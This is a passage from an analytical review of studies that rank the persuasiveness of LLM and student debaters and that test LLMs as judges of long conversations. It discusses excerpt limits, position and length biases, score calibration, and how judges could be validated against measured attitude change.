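The researchers conclude that LLMs dominate perceived persuasiveness but fall sharply under formal rules, where people are competitive. The full rankings support a weaker version of this. The LLMs' average place fell from 5th to 8th, and the students' average rose from 16th to about 14th. If we pair every LLM version with every student, the LLM ranks higher in all 117 pairs by the crowdworkers' choices and in 90 of them under the formal rules. The LLMs lost part of their lead but still did better than most of the students. (The paper counts six students in the formal top ten, but its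 table lists five.)

The two rankings order 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters differently. They agree more often than chance only because both tend to place the LLMs above the students. They agree on 39 of the 78 pairs of students, as we would expect by chance, and on 14 of the 36 pairs of LLM versions. The crowdworkers' ranking therefore doesn't help predict which of two students did better under the formal rules.

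### What the formal result measures

The researchers call the formal ranking "logical persuasiveness", but its rules depend on who concedes, not on whether the arguments are sound. A debater could win with a false statistic if the opponent conceded.

Whether an LLM has conceded also depends on the LLM itself, since the platform has no neutral referee. A model that never admits defeat can't lose, although it can draw. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede, and that an independent referee might produce different winners. They also told the multi-agent versions that conceding and retracting were the least persuasive moves. For students, GPT-4o labelled each sentence, but its macro F1 on a test of 60 sentences was only a little above 0.6, mostly because it confused requests for reasons with other questions. Those mistakes matter less than a missed concession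 would, because only a concession or a retraction ends the debate.

The formal ranking also uses little data on the students, who filled 60 seats in total, fewer than five each on average, compared with 36 for each LLM version. Student 10 could easily have come first by luck. Mistral Medium's plain version came second without ever debating a person.

### What a four-turn excerpt leaves out

Speaker A's two turns in a four-turn excerpt total at most ten sentences. If a debate had 40 turns, the crowdworkers saw only a tenth of it. Excerpts of equal length are quick to read and mostly hide who won, unless they come from the end of the debate. However, raters can't judge from them any skill that takes longer to show.

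For example, an excerpt from the start of Conversation B would show Ben making a claim and then agreeing with an objection to it, but not his later answer about ticket machines, which may be what changed Ruth's mind. An excerpt from the end would show that answer without the earlier exchange. In a longer debate, judges working from an excerpt could also miss a debater who contradicts an earlier claim, ignores an objection for ten turns, or gets the opponent to accept a small point and builds on it later. Fluent, well-organised sentences look just as good in an excerpt as in the whole debate, so short excerpts probably favour debaters who write well over those who plan well.

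The opponents also differed: the LLM versions faced another LLM in 89% of their debates, and the students did so in 60%. We can't tell from the published rankings whether an LLM opponent made Speaker A look better or worse, but the difference was systematic, so more votes wouldn't remove any bias it caused.

Counting votes also overestimates the evidence about each student. Each debater's score draws on 882 votes, but for a typical student those votes are on excerpts from about five debates. If one of those half-hour debates went badly, it affects nearly 200 votes.

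This also limits what we can learn from the stability of the ranking. The researchers fitted separate rankings for groups of crowdworkers. Left-leaning judges ordered 3% of the pairs of debaters differently from the crowdworkers as a whole, right-leaning judges 11%, and the 58 judges aged over 70 about 22%. So people with different politics largely agreed on the overall order even though they often disagreed on single comparisons. But all the groups judged excerpts from the same debates, and each group's votes counted toward the overall ranking. New debates between the same people might produce a different order.

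### LLM judges of whole debates

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tested LLMs as judges of whole debates. They collected 51 text debates, 38 between a person and an LLM and 13 between two LLMs. Five professional annotators assessed the arguments in each debate, for example whether the reasons were relevant and how convincing the argument was, and picked a winner or declared a draw. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1, all now several generations old, did the same.

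De Wynter and Yuan describe the agreement between the LLMs and people as near chance. The weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a scale as a smaller error, ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. The annotators agreed much more with each other, at 0.86 for the questions about arguments, so vague questions can't explain most of the gap. On the question of who won, though, the kappa between annotators was only 0.41.

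The LLM judges also favored Player 2. People picked Player 1 in 39% of debates and Player 2 in 37%, and called the rest a draw. The LLMs picked Player 2 in 62% on average and almost never called a draw. When a person debated an LLM, the LLM was Player 2, so the judges may have preferred the LLM's writing or whoever spoke second. The usual swap test can't separate these explanations, because reversing the order of turns would make a debate incoherent. A researcher would need other debates in which the LLM spoke first.

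The LLM judges were also less consistent than people. When people scored the strength of each argument and then named a winner, they chose the player with the higher total in 73% of debates, compared with 55% on average for the LLMs. A mismatch between scores and winner isn't necessarily a mistake, since one decisive argument can win a debate, but that should apply equally to people's judgments.

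De Wynter and Yuan also measured actual persuasion by converting the debates to audio and playing them to 15 listeners, who rated their agreement with the topic before and after. The five who didn't know an AI was involved said they had changed their position 62% of the time. The figure was about 34% for the five who knew at least one speaker was an AI and about 35% for the five who knew which one. With so few people in each group, one or two impressionable listeners could produce much of that difference. The listeners also agreed poorly about who had won, with a kappa of 0.31 between groups.

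The judges in this study chose the better speaker within one debate. This avoids some problems because both speakers share a topic and a history. But each speaker is also the other's listener, so a judge still can't tell whether a speaker argued well or faced a weak opponent. The speaker who wins the debate also may not be the one who changes the audience's views.

### LLM judges of conversations that aren't about persuasion

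The other tests of LLM judges on long material concern helpfulness, accuracy, enjoyment or writing quality. They show how well a judge handles two long inputs, but not whether it can recognise persuasion.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about a scientific paper, a medical abstract or a company's financial report. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations and planted a flaw in a single turn of one of them. The flaw might be an invented answer, a contradiction of something the assistant said earlier, or a failure to follow an instruction from the start of the conversation. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. After automatic checks and some removals, 652 of the 1,200 pairs remained.

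The 21 judges differed widely in accuracy. Tang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which judges compete against pairs, and a judge "wins" if it gets a pair right. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 1959 Elo points, and the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, scored 762. Weaker judges tended to attribute every flaw to evasion, and the worst one did so about 42 percentage points too often. Rewriting the prompt didn't help much. None of four revised prompts raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the accuracy of the older Opus 4.6.

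Two of the LLM judges also ranked higher on pairs they had written themselves. When Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second place among the judges to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. An LLM that judges persuasive conversations written by its own model family could have a similar advantage, or could be too generous to them.

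RankJudge controls the listener better than PERSUASIO does. Both conversations in a pair have the same type of user, such as sceptical, misinformed or unfocused, and both users create the same opportunity for the flaw. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, both users ask something the document doesn't cover. A persuasion study could do the same by having both listeners raise the question of lost fares. But a persuasive conversation may lack the known location and right answer that a planted flaw has.

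Tang and colleagues also had the judges score single conversations from 1 to 10 for a sample of 100 pairs. The two methods ranked the judges similarly (a Spearman correlation of 0.81), but some judges were clearly better at one than the other. On average, the strongest judge scored the good conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones, while the weakest three scored them less than 1 point higher. These results compare the judges, not the methods, so they don't show whether comparing or scoring finds more flaws.

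### Conversations too long to compare

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about how it went. The researchers turned the answers into a success score from 0 to 1, which measures something like how enjoyable the conversation was, not how persuasive.

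Two such recordings together are too long for many models. Züfle and colleagues therefore cut the audio into sliding windows, had the judge compare one snippet from each conversation at a time, and picked the conversation that won more of these comparisons. For text, they gave the judge both transcripts.

The table shows how often each judge picked the more successful conversation. "Ordinary pairs" are 1,000 pairs whose success scores differ by more than 0.1. "Extreme pairs" match each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The first row shows the results of a rule that always picks the longer transcript.

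| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Extreme pairs, scoring | Extreme pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer transcript | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, text | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, text | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 62.1% | 59.3% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, text | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
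| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |

The strongest text judge did slightly better when comparing two conversations than when scoring them one at a time. The two models that were weakest at comparing did much better at scoring, where they were among the best. When comparing, they picked the conversation they saw first about 90% of the time. On ordinary pairs, no judge beat the length rule by more than about 5 points, and these figures slightly overstate the judges' performance because Züfle and colleagues report the best of several prompts for each judge.

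Sliding windows solve the length problem but create others. Each snippet counts equally, so a decisive moment gets only one vote. If Ben spends eight windows listening to Ruth and one changing her mind, he could lose eight to one. The windows of the two conversations also don't line up any better than their turns did. Majority voting strengthens position bias instead of averaging it out. If a judge picks the first snippet 90% of the time regardless of content, the conversation in the first slot will win a majority of nine windows about 99.9% of the time.

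Longer conversations tended to be the better ones in CANDOR, presumably because people who enjoy a conversation keep talking. The opposite was true in a second collection of 200 phone calls, in which a person booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. When people judged whether the agent had completed the task, the shorter call was the better one in 65% of pairs. Most LLM judges did no better than always picking the shorter call, while one person matched the others 84% of the time. A judge with a fixed preference for longer or shorter conversations will therefore be wrong in one of these settings. We don't know which preference would suit persuasion, where a short conversation can mean quick agreement or a quick refusal.

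### Position and length bias in other long material

Position bias can be severe on long inputs, though longer inputs don't always make it worse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which covers long documents such as research reports, creative writing and medical reviews, but not conversations or persuasion. On pairs of creative texts averaging about 3,500 tokens, the share of verdicts that were contradictory after the two texts swapped positions ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews it ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%, and the worst judge was the much newer GPT-5.2, so a strong general model won't necessarily judge long texts consistently.

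Four strong judges mostly became less accurate as research reports, scientific surveys and chains of reasoning got longer, but some did better on longer creative texts. In one case from the benchmark, a user asked how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. The reply ran to about 12,000 tokens but gave that problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87. A judge that mistakes broad coverage for an answer in this way could also favor a persuader who talks at length without answering Ruth's question about lost fares.

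Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *MTalk-Bench* that LLM judges of spoken dialogue showed both position and length bias. The judges compared replies from ten speech models and from human speakers on how well they handled meaning, tone of voice or background sound, not on persuasiveness. The LLMs matched people's choices when one reply was clearly better or the criteria were explicit.

The LLM judges ranked the human speakers lower than people did. People placed them fifth of the eleven competitors, Gemini 2.5 Pro ninth, GPT-4o Realtime tenth and Qwen-Omni-Turbo last. The gaps in rating were small, so the exact ranks mean little, but all three LLMs erred in the same direction. De Wynter and Yuan's judges also leaned towards the LLM debater. If an LLM judge had ranked the PERSUASIO debaters, its preference for LLM writing could have inflated the models' lead over the students.

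### Four ways to avoid comparing whole conversations

| Method | Main advantage | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare matched excerpts | Equal length, and less text for the judge | Anything that develops over many turns |
| Compare single replies to the same history | Same listener and same situation | The persuader's longer plan |
| Score each whole dialogue | The judge sees everything, with no first or second slot | Scores from different judges aren't on one scale |
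| Ask the listener after every turn | Shows when the listener's view changed | The questions may change the conversation |

Researchers can match excerpts more closely than PERSUASIO did by matching what the listener has just said, as well as topic, side and length. For example, both excerpts could begin with an objection about cost. This makes the turns easier to compare, but it excludes conversations in which the listener never raised that objection, perhaps because the persuader had already addressed it.

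A researcher can go further by comparing single replies. They stop Conversation B when Ruth asks who would replace the lost fares, have Ana and Ben each write an answer, and ask judges which is more persuasive. Both answers have the same listener and history, and judges don't see Ruth's reaction, which could give away the result. This is an ordinary pairwise comparison of two short texts, so findings about such comparisons apply. But the history came from Ben's conversation, so his answer may fit it better. The method also gives no credit to a persuader who would have steered Ruth away from the question. Using histories from both persuaders' conversations reduces the first problem but not the second.

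Scoring whole dialogues suits weaker judges, as the results for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 show. The main difficulty is that LLM judges, like people, use the scale differently. Züfle and colleagues' remedy is to have each new judge score the same 32 conversations, for which people's scores are known, and then to convert its scores so that their average and spread match the human ones:

converted score = 0.785 + 0.094 × (s − m) / d

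Here s is the judge's score, m and d are the average and standard deviation of its scores on the 32 conversations, and 0.785 and 0.094 are the human average and standard deviation. If a judge's average is 6 with a standard deviation of 1, a 7 becomes 0.879. The conversion never changes how a judge ranks two conversations, so it makes judges comparable without making them more accurate. Using it for persuasion would require measured attitude changes for the 32 conversations instead of enjoyment scores.

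The last method doesn't need a judge. The researcher asks Ruth for her support from 0 to 100 after each of Ben's turns. If her answers are 20, 26 and 35, most of the change came after his last turn, about ticket machines. Her answers reflect her starting point, which a judge would have to guess. But Ruth may have needed the earlier turns to take the last one seriously, so we can't credit the whole 9-point rise to that turn. Answering the same question three times may also make her defend her first answer, or notice that Ben is trying to change it. A control group that answers only before and after the conversation would show how much the extra questions affect the answers.

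A researcher could also have an LLM play Ruth, because a simulated listener can start from the same point with every persuader. This removes differences between listeners but assumes that the LLM reacts as Ruth would. On ChangeMyView, the best of eight models matched the real posters' reactions to single replies only 59% of the time.

### The missing test against attitude change

No published study seems to have had LLM judges choose the more persuasive of two full conversations and checked their choices against measured attitude change. The PERSUASIO researchers had human judges compare excerpts and didn't measure attitudes. De Wynter and Yuan used LLM judges, whole debates and before-and-after surveys, but their judges picked the winner of each debate instead of comparing two debates.

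Such a test is harder to run than one for texts, because a conversation happens only once. A researcher can give Text A to 300 readers and average their reactions, but Conversation A has one real listener. Suppose, as in the earlier example with texts, that one persuader changes people's support by 2 points more than another on average, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. If each persuader talks to one randomly chosen person, the better persuader's listener will change more only about 53% of the time, so even a judge who always knew which listener had changed more would pick the better persuader only that often.

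The researcher could play recordings to many other people, as de Wynter and Yuan did, but that measures the effect on an audience, not on the person Ben was answering. To compare persuaders, she would need many conversations for each of them, with listeners assigned at random. She would then have LLM judges compare the transcripts, without the listeners' closing remarks, and check whether the persuaders with the highest Bradley-Terry scores also had the largest average effect on their listeners. With the figures above, telling two persuaders apart reliably would take about 1,570 conversations for each, the same as the number of readers needed for two texts. Fewer would be enough if the persuaders differed more, as a strong LLM and a reluctant student might.
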